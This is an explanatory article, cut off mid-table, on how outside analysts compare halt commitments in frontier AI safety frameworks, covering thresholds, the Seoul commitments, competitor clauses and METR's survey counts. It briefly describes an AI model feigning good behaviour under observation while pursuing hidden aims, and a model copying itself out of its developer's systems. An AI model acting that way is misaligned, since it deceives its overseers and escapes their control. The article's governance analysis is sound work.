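# How outside analysts compare halt commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks

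## What is a halt commitment, and who compares them?

A halt commitment is an AI company's written promise to stop developing or deploying a model under stated conditions. Companies make these promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as a model helping amateurs build biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI safety research nonprofit METR, found that twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

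Each company writes its own framework, although California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now specify some of the contents. The wording varies considerably, and one company may promise to halt outright while another keeps the choice open. Knowing that both companies have a framework isn't enough to see this difference, so several outside groups compare the documents themselves.

Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write that all such documents are meant to outline how a company manages risk and to justify the claim that its practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Their study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management.

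### The if-then rule

Anthropic published its framework, the first of its kind, on 19 September 2023. In a statement titled Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the framework's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its capabilities outran its safety procedures. A week after the framework appeared, METR (then called ARC Evals) set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to METR, a good framework specifies which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the company needs, and whether the company is prepared to pause if it cannot improve those protections in time.

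*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. It reduces a halt commitment to a formula. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls thresholds an essential element of every framework.

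The conditional form is politically attractive because, Karnofsky argues, someone who expects dangerous models within a year and someone who never expects them can accept the same rule. The first expects it to require real safeguards soon, while the second expects little more than some testing.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model called Wren. Under the developer's framework, a model reaches a threshold if it can guide a person with one introductory biology course through making a known pathogen. The developer starts with a quick test, a few hundred written questions about laboratory work. A poor score would show that Wren is below the threshold, since a model that fails the questions could hardly coach a novice. Wren outscores biologists, so the developer runs a slower test. Two groups of novices attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, one group with Wren's help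 and the other with only a search engine. The Wren group does much better, and the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold.

The framework now requires two safeguards. Filters must stop users from getting weapons advice out of Wren, even with trick prompts, called jailbreaks. The developer must also guard Wren's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that a terrorist group could not steal them. If both safeguards are ready, Wren goes on sale and nothing halts. If outside testers break the filters, the developer holds Wren back until the filters improve. If the filters work but the security review goes badly, holding Wren back is not enough, because a thief with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. The developer must then secure the copy it has and stop building anything stronger until its security is strong enough.

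Real tests leave more doubt than Wren's. A model may look harmless until it gets different prompts or extra tools, or look dangerous only because it has memorized similar questions. Some frameworks therefore include a buffer, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, so that the "then" part takes effect when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present.

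A company may also put steps between missing safeguards and a full halt, as Anthropic did in version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, its chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those measures failed, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

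Stelling and colleagues restate the rule in the vocabulary of risk management, which they borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first decides how much risk it will tolerate, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. It then picks two measurable indicators: a key risk indicator, such as a test score, that stands in for danger, and a key control indicator that stands in for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold of its own, and the company should be able to show by modeling why the two thresholds together keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. If the company cannot reach the control threshold, the framework should commit it to pausing development or deployment until it can. A halt commitment therefore depends on both measurements, and if a company leaves either one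 vague, outsiders will find it hard to tell when the halt is due.

### Development halts and deployment halts

Wren's developer faced two kinds of halt. A deployment halt means not releasing a model, or withdrawing one already on the market. A development halt means stopping the training or further improvement of a model.

METR gives separate reasons for halting deployment and halting development. Deployment becomes unsafe when broad access would let people misuse a model because its safeguards are too weak or its developer has none for a new kind of risk. Development can become unsafe even before release, because someone may steal the model from the company's servers. Some dangers also call for action during training. METR's example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing aims of its own.

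The framework of G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, ties each halt to one type of safeguard. G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and it must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. OpenAI's first framework based its halts on the severity of the risk. It rated each model's risk after safeguards on a four-level scale. A model still at "high" could be developed further but not deployed, while one at "critical" could be neither deployed nor developed further.

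A company can promise to halt deployment without promising to halt development, or the reverse. Amazon says that it will not deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds until it has adequate safeguards, and METR lists that promise only under deployment halts. METR lists Magic, a California startup that works on automating code and research, only under development halts. Magic promises to stop further development if its models pass set benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready.

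Part of the explanation is that the two promises address different worries. A company that sees the danger mainly in its customers' behavior can deal with it by controlling release. A deployment halt is also much easier to offer, because the company loses the income from one product but can continue its research, whereas a development halt can make it lose its place among the leaders. A company with no frontier product on sale has only training to halt.

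The distinction is less clear in two cases. The first is a model that a company uses only in-house, for instance to speed up its own AI research. A promise that covers only public release does not restrict this use. METR wrote in 2023 that a developer unable to prevent misuse should refrain from deploying the system "including internally," and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety review before large internal deployments of models that could automate such research. The second case is a model whose weights the developer has published. A deployment halt works only before publication, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

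### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies promised both halts in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The document has eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduces in full. Under the second, each company sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and under the third, it explains how its safeguards will keep risk within them. The fourth contains the halt commitment. Companies are to describe processes under which they continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the thresholds.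 "In the extreme," they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below them.

On its plain reading, the commitment covers training as well as release, so a framework that promises only to halt deployment meets half of what the company signed. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate," and the preamble allows them to change their approaches if they publish their reasons. The text sets no penalty. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

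Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models compete with those of several signatories, were not among the twenty.

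### The assessors

METR expected from the start that third parties would compare and criticize frameworks, but at first few did. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman complained that almost nobody paid attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether the companies followed them. Public discussion went no further than noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not.

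Zach Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) presents a website that sets out what AI companies should do for safety and evaluates some of them against it. He built the site alone, with no funding or affiliation. The site also lists companies' promises, but Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' commitments* (2024) explains that this list is separate from the scores. METR's survey began in August 2024 with *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which covered the three detailed frameworks that existed then.

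Two more assessors use letter grades. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, built its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether the sixteen original signatories had done what they promised by the February 2025 deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is broader in scope. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts use that evidence to grade nine companies.

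| Assessor | First date | Material read | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch (Zach Stein-Perlman) | 2024 | Companies' public promises and safety practices | Scorecard, with a separate list of commitments |
| METR | August 2024 | Published safety frameworks | List of shared elements with quoted clauses |
| SaferAI | 2024; study with 65 criteria in 2025 | Published safety frameworks | Percentage |
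| Future of Life Institute | December 2024 | Frameworks, other public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a company survey | Letter grade |
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Signatories' published responses to the Seoul commitments | Tracker with letter grades |

Stelling and colleagues call work like METR's descriptive, because it reports what the frameworks contain without scoring them, and they call the rest evaluative. The assessors are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. When the two organizations agree about a company, part of the agreement may come from this shared material.

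Regulators can use these comparisons to check frameworks against legal requirements, and investors can use them to judge a company's exposure to AI risk, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Businesses that build products on another company's model can see what risks they might inherit. Campaigners use the findings to argue for regulation. The AI companies are also an audience, because once one of them has made a particular promise, its rivals have a harder time calling it impractical. The Future of Life Institute openly aims to create reputational pressure to counter the commercial rewards for moving fast.

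Some of that pressure comes through the press. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the institute's latest index, but noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He cited the fact that more than half of them had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. This suggests that companies care how they look in the index, though answering a questionnaire doesn't commit them to a halt.

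## What makes a halt commitment firm or conditional?

Every halt commitment applies only if a model turns out to be dangerous, so analysts focus on the conditions that let a company continue even then. A firm commitment names the trigger and the action and leaves the company no stated choice about acting. A conditional commitment depends on the company's discretion, competitors' conduct or another qualification. Few clauses are entirely firm or entirely conditional, so it helps to check each for six features: the verb, the trigger, what stops, who decides, what ends the halt, and whether competitors' behavior can relax the rule.

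### Reading a halt clause

The verb is the easiest feature to check. A company makes a promise if it writes that it "will" pause, but not if it writes that it "may," since it was always free to pause. "As appropriate" and "when necessary" have much the same effect as "may," since the company decides what is appropriate or necessary.

Strong wording does little to make a halt commitment firm if nobody can tell when the commitment applies. METR's survey quotes Microsoft's promise that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The wording is firm, but Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient. Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. One of xAI's criteria for deploying a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. But a measurable threshold can still be lax. Another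 of xAI's criteria is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie, so a model that gave dishonest answers 49 percent of the time would meet it.

A halt can apply to training, internal use, a planned release or a model that customers already have. Its severity also varies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some frameworks include deleting a model's weights, while others include only a pause in development. After a pause, the dangerous model still exists and might be stolen.

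The firmness of a halt commitment also depends on who decides. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a threshold can inform a decision without determining it. Crossing it might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, and the regulator might have the power to veto the company's plans. A halt is firmer if the power to call it off belongs to someone other than the person whose product it delays.

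The condition for ending a halt matters as much as the condition that triggers it. A company could resume after a few meetings if it only has to decide what its safeguards should be, but it may wait for years if the safeguards have to work first.

A company can also write a halt clause that is firm in all these respects and undo it with a competitor clause elsewhere in the framework. A competitor clause measures risk against other companies' models or relaxes safeguards because of what competitors do. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implied comparisons of this kind in at least six of thirteen frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The passages they quote do not mention halting. But a company has to halt only when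 its safeguards fall short of the framework's requirements, so lowering those requirements can remove the obligation to halt.

### Four clauses from 2025

The table applies all six features to clauses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The clauses come from the framework versions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic has since replaced its version with *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 (2026).

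| Feature | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Meta, version 1.1 (July 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "Will not train," "will pause" | "Halt," in a column of guidelines | "Will stop" | "May" |
| Trigger | A described ability that calls for a security standard Anthropic cannot yet meet | A described ability at the Critical level, with a speed measure for AI self-improvement | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | xAI's own judgment for a shutdown, numerical limits for release |
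| What stops | Training of comparable or stronger models; other steps cover release, internal use and models already released | Further development; a lower threshold covers release | Development; a lower threshold covers release | A running system |
| Who decides | Anthropic; its chief executive and a safety officer can approve interim measures instead | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group | Meta | xAI |
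| What ends the halt | The security standard is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Meta has identified adequate mitigations | The shutdown is temporary by its own wording |
| Competitor clause | Yes, as a separate provision | Yes, as a separate provision with several conditions | Yes, inside the trigger | None among those that Williams and colleagues identified |

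Anthropic made the firmest promise about training. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a security standard called ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. The standard protects the model's weights from theft by criminals and other non-state actors. If Anthropic cannot meet it, the company will not train models of comparable or greater capability. It checks this during pretraining, the long first stage of training, by comparing the new model's abilities with those of the model that triggered the requirement. If thorough testing cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below this capability threshold, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed it.

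The clause could still fail to bind in several ways. The two people who could approve interim measures would also judge whether those measures were good enough. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Timing created another gap. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. Once the company had met the ASL-3 security standard, the clause could require a halt under that standard only if its security slipped. The next standard that could require a halt was the stricter ASL-4. Anthropic had not yet published what ASL-4 would involve, but it promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the corresponding threshold.

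OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). At the higher threshold, Critical, it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level. On a literal reading, OpenAI could resume once it had written the standard down. Another passage partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but someone still has to judge what is sufficient.

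OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the leadership can reject its recommendations and accept the remaining risk, with oversight from a board committee. One version of the self-improvement trigger is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI correctly calls this a "lagging indicator," since the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it. The other version, "a superhuman research-scientist agent," could give an earlier warning but is much harder to measure. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the framework "isn't much of a commitment," and added that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response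 to Critical capabilities.

Meta's halt commitment uses a verb as strong as Anthropic's. Meta says it will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and it cannot mitigate the risk. In one such scenario, small groups of people with low or moderate skills learn to carry out complex chemical and biological procedures. The word "uniquely" weakens the commitment, because Meta defines it to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model." If a rival has already released a model that can do the same, the halt does not apply, however dangerous both models are. Two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week could each argue that the other's model made its own not unique. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

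Meta can also get out of a halt by changing its deployment plans or its test. The risk has to be one that Meta cannot mitigate "in the proposed deployment context," so a model too dangerous to offer as a download might fall below the threshold if Meta kept the weights and sold access instead. When a model seems to reach the threshold, Meta first pauses and looks for other barriers to a catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This lets Meta revise the test after a model has failed it, although the motive is reasonable, since a model that explains how to make a pathogen is less dangerous if nobody can obtain the ingredients.

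xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. It could leave the system running in any circumstances without breaking its word. A shutdown also applies to a system in operation, so xAI could carry out the threat in full and continue training the next model. The company was more exact about release, where it gave the numerical limits on restricted answers and dishonesty, though it introduced its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize." Someone who looked only for numbers would therefore think well of xAI's framework, while someone who looked only at the verbs would put it last of the four.

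### Criteria proposed before the scoring

Researchers proposed ways to judge frameworks when only a few existed. The Federation of American Scientists set out nine criteria in *Scaling AI Safely*, its response to a request for comments from NIST, the US standards agency, and applied them to the first frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Four of the nine criteria directly concern halts. A company should define its thresholds clearly and quantitatively enough that outsiders can hold it to them. It should commit in advance to particular measures at each threshold, which may include restricting development or deployment and deleting the weights. The measures must be effective against a catastrophe, and the company needs a governance structure that ensures people carry them out. The remaining criteria cover the range of risks, the company's appetite for risk, its testing procedures, updates to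 the framework and the publication of results. Publication matters indirectly, because outsiders who never see the results cannot tell that a model has reached a threshold.

The federation's review showed that even a firm halt can come too late. OpenAI's first framework defined the critical level of model autonomy partly as the ability to "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security," or copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI promised enough safeguards to bring the risk from such a model back down. But the federation argued that a model that can escape makes the other safeguards useless, and that a more robust rule would forbid training or possessing a model that even came close to being able to do so.

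The federation also objected to an early clause about competitors. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might substantially loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for instance if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The federation warned that this could undermine the credibility of Anthropic's other promises if the company could at any time point to a developer it considered reckless. Anthropic did promise to act only in consultation with governments, a safeguard that later versions of the clause lacked.

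The federation wanted to preserve some discretion because tests for dangerous capabilities were new and unreliable. A developer that only followed the written procedure might rely on an obsolete test when its own judgment would have been better. This is the best argument for some flexibility in a halt clause, but it supports discretion to stop early far more than discretion to continue.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) grades frameworks on seven criteria, which are broken down into 21 indicators. Grades for each criterion run from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). A framework earns an A if it fully satisfies the criterion, any improvement would be marginal, and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means that the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, but the effort falls just short of what the stakes warrant.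 The rubric has no criterion specifically for halts, but all seven can be relevant to them.

| Criterion | Number of indicators | What graders judge | Bearing on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3 | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it | Whether stopping at this threshold would prevent the harm |
| Robustness | 4 | Allowance for uncertainty | Whether the company stops before the threshold, with a safety margin |
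| Feasibility | 3 | How difficult the commitments are to meet | Whether the required safeguards can exist in time, and whether the company can afford to wait for them |
| Compliance | 4 | How likely the company is to comply | Who is responsible for the halt, and what they gain or lose by it |
| Empowerment | 2 | Whether the staff in charge have resources and autonomy | Whether they have protection from a product team that wants to release |
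| Transparency | 3 | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | How precise the verb and the trigger are |
| External scrutiny | 2 | Whether third parties review the framework and its implementation | Whether auditors would notice a halt that never happened |

Transparency is the criterion most closely tied to wording, since Alaga and colleagues want companies to avoid ambiguous terms. But a company that plainly says it "may" halt could do well on clarity while promising nothing. The feasibility criterion can even work against a firm halt commitment, because a promise the company would struggle to keep earns a lower grade than a modest one. That is defensible if the grade is meant to predict what will happen. In a single overall grade, however, competent management could mask a weak halt clause, which is one reason to grade the criteria separately, as Alaga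 and colleagues recommend.

Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to apply their rubric: a survey, preferably of more than 20 independent experts; a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then revise their grades; or an audit with access to confidential information. An audit suits halts best, because people without inside access cannot see whether staff have the authority to stop a training run. Alaga and colleagues graded only imaginary frameworks, as an illustration. They acknowledged that graders would have to rely on judgment, that all seven criteria count equally although they are unlikely to be equally important, and that the rubric contains no sample commitments. A company with a poor grade would therefore not learn from the rubric how to word its commitments. Stelling and colleagues later scored real frameworks, and one of their 65 criteria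 covers whether a company puts development on hold when it cannot achieve the required safeguards.

### The argument over competitor clauses

The case for a competitor clause is easiest to see with Wren, the invented model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Suppose its developer cannot get the filters to work, and a rival has been selling an equally capable model without filters for six months. Anyone who wants the dangerous advice can already buy it, so holding Wren back makes the public hardly any safer, while the developer loses income and perhaps its place among the leading companies.

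Anthropic wrote that if another developer had crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from lowering its own would be "small." OpenAI wrote that such a developer would limit how far OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk. Google DeepMind argues more broadly that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, but Williams and colleagues suspect that companies may have it in mind, since safeguards take money and time.

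In its 2025 report on thresholds, *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between two kinds of baseline. A company can fix its standard at a point in time, such as 2023, and never adjust it. This is clear and consistent, but it could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and the forum doubts that companies could keep it up without industry-wide standards. Or the company can measure marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what is already possible. The forum concedes that this may produce "risk creep," in which many small increases add up to a large one. The concession carries some weight because the forum's members are the same six companies whose frameworks, according to Williams and colleagues, include comparisons with competitors.

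Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, who also led the work on the rubric, examined this problem in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. They warned that under a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe compared with the one before while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

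A halt commitment that compares each new model's risk with that of models already on sale can let the total risk keep rising without triggering a halt. Suppose companies may release any model that raises the risk of a catastrophe by less than 10 percent, and each new model raises it by 5 percent. Every release passes when compared with the models already on sale, but after ten releases the risk is about 63 percent higher than at the start. Against a fixed baseline, the second release would fail, because two increases of 5 percent compound to 10.25 percent. These numbers are invented, and real risks are far harder to measure, but risk can build up this way even if no company acts recklessly.

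*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warns that using those models as a baseline could make risk grow exponentially. For models with downloadable weights, it calls the practice "a slippery slope." *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats Chen and Alaga's concern, so the problem was still unsolved a year later. Chen and Alaga recommend only that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

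Williams and colleagues question whether the argument for competitor clauses holds even for a single release. To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that the rival's model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Judging capability is difficult even for a company's own models. Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had definitively crossed the threshold when it released the model with stronger protections. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential. Anthropic's clause is especially hard to apply because it covers a competitor "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, which might mean forecasting the abilities of a model that nobody outside the competitor has used.

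Wren's developer would also have to know something about the people it fears, who might never have heard of the rival's model or might find it too difficult to run. They might also achieve more with both models than with either alone. Accidents are a simpler case, since bad medical advice from a chatbot harms more people as more people use unsafe models. The argument for competitor clauses is weakest when the concern is that a model will escape human control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability, and the two might also interact in ways that make matters worse.

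Some analysts argue that competitor clauses let the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. One defector could cause the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or the decline could be too gradual for anyone to notice. These analysts find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also suggest that a company might increase its legal liability by invoking such a clause, because it could hardly claim that a harm was unforeseeable after recognizing the risk and guarding against it.

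Some clauses that let a developer respond to a rival weaken its halt commitment less than others. To adjust its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation, but only OpenAI's clause includes a promise to announce the adjustment itself. Meta would have no adjustment to announce, because under its definition of "uniquely" the threshold moves whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

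OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a rival sets no fixed minimum for its safeguards. If the rival dropped all of its safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own without breaking the promise. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could commit to safety standards as stringent as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check compliance. This would prevent any one company from undercutting the rest, but it would protect the public only if the baseline was already safe.

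## What does METR's survey count as a halt commitment?

METR counts a company's safety framework as having a halt commitment if it contains a passage about stopping when safeguards are not ready. By that test, nine of twelve frameworks contained a deployment halt in December 2025 and eight contained a development halt. METR does not rate how firm the passages are, so the counts include both Amazon's statement that it will not deploy a model until it has put further safeguards in place and NVIDIA's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary."

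### One element becomes two

METR helped invent the kind of framework it surveys. In 2023 it published sample language that companies could adopt for each component of a framework. Eleven months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks, and METR listed eight elements that all three shared.

METR defined "Conditions for Halting Development and Deployment" as a commitment to stop deploying models and, "if necessary," to halt their development if dangerous capabilities emerged before better safeguards were ready. Even among three frameworks, the commitments matched this definition only loosely. Google DeepMind wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols," such as more precise early-warning tests, so a halt was only one of its options.

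METR updated the survey in November 2024, mainly to quote Anthropic's new framework, and kept deployment halts and development halts as a joint element. In March 2025, METR extended the survey to twelve frameworks and gave each type of halt its own entry. The December 2025 edition covers the same twelve companies and keeps the two entries. METR's list of its publications up to 5 November 2026 includes no later edition.

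| Edition | Frameworks | Entry for halts | Deployment halts | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 3 | Joint | 3, counted jointly | 3, counted jointly |
| November 2024 | 3 | Joint | 3, counted jointly | 3, counted jointly |
| March 2025 | 12 | Separate | 8 | 7 |
| December 2025 | 12 | Separate | 9 | 8 |

The split made the survey more informative, because a joint entry would have given Amazon, which promises only a deployment halt, the same mark as Microsoft, which promises both. It also changed where METR quoted some passages. In 2024, METR quoted OpenAI's rule against deploying high-risk models, but not under halts. In March 2025, it also quoted the rule under deployment halts. A rule that requires certain safeguards before release also forbids release without them, so METR has to decide case by case whether such a rule counts as a halt.

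### How METR decides that a halt is present

METR briefly defines each element and explains why it matters. It then quotes the matching passages from each framework, usually with page numbers. A framework with a matching passage counts as having the element.

METR defines a development halt as a company's commitment to stop development if a dangerous capability has emerged and adequate safeguards are not yet in place. Its definition of a deployment halt has the same structure. Read strictly, these definitions would exclude several passages that METR quotes under them, because some contain no commitment and others don't mention safeguards.

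METR took its elements from the first three frameworks and then checked whether the nine later ones had them too. The survey therefore measures how closely a framework resembles those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024, and it doesn't record other ways a company might limit risk. In the March 2025 edition, METR acknowledges that the frameworks differ substantially, and that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophes. METR also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung but leaves them out of the counts, so a company missing from the survey may still have made commitments.

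The main advantage of this method is that readers can check it. Anyone who doubts that NVIDIA has promised to halt can read the relevant sentence and decide, which is harder to do with a percentage or a letter grade. In *Published company policies*, its index of the frameworks, METR writes that listing a document is not an endorsement and that it hopes to enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique." The same page offers example frameworks and invites companies considering a framework to get in touch, so if METR awarded grades, it might sometimes be grading frameworks based on its own advice.

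### The December 2025 counts

| | Development halt present | Development halt absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deployment halt present** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| **Deployment halt absent** | Magic, NVIDIA | Cohere |

Eleven of the twelve frameworks contain a halt to development or deployment, but only six contain both. All twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments, which cover both halts. So even on METR's lenient test, half of the frameworks lack at least one halt that the company had agreed to.

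Development halts were also less common than most of the other elements. In March 2025, METR found them in seven frameworks, tied for the lowest count with efforts to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. It found measures to protect model weights in eleven frameworks and deployment safeguards in eleven.

The counts rose by one each between March and December, for different reasons. xAI gained its mark for a deployment halt after rewriting its framework. The draft METR read in March had "X%" in place of most of its limits, with suggested figures in brackets, and xAI said it would choose the real ones later. By December the framework had numerical limits for release, which gave it a condition that a model could fail.

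NVIDIA's new mark for a development halt is harder to explain. Both editions of the survey quote the same sentence about fine-tuning from page 12 of NVIDIA's document, which suggests that the company had not entirely rewritten it. METR may have counted a remark that it passed over the first time. If so, its count of commitments to halt development rose even though no company had promised anything new.

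Cohere is the only company with neither halt commitment. Its framework mainly addresses risks to the businesses that buy its models, such as insecure code and discriminatory outcomes. In March, METR found only three of its nine elements in the framework: security for model weights, accountability, and a procedure for updates. Capability thresholds were among the missing elements, and without one, a company has no defined point at which to halt.

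But METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's or NVIDIA's framework in March either, and it now credits both with a halt commitment. Naver's condition is that its safeguards have "proven effective," while NVIDIA would pause "when necessary." Both companies state the action they would take but specify very little about what would trigger it.

METR's decision not to count a commitment can be as debatable as a decision to count one. METR gives Magic no mark for a deployment halt. Yet in a footnote to the August 2024 edition, METR credits Magic with a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them for dangerous capabilities and putting mitigations in place. In the March 2025 edition, METR quotes Magic's statement that safeguards will be required before wide release if those tests find a dangerous capability, but lists it under deployment safeguards. Magic's statement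 seems at least as strong as the one for which Naver gets a mark, that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards work.

### The wording behind "present"

The table below sets out the passages that METR quotes in its December 2025 edition for seven of the eleven companies with a halt.

| Company | Halt METR marks | Action in the quoted wording | When it applies | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
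| Amazon | Deployment | "Will not deploy" | The model has reached a threshold and Amazon's safeguards cannot appropriately reduce the risk | Amazon has "identified and implemented" more safeguards |
| Microsoft | Both | "Will pause development and deployment" | Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
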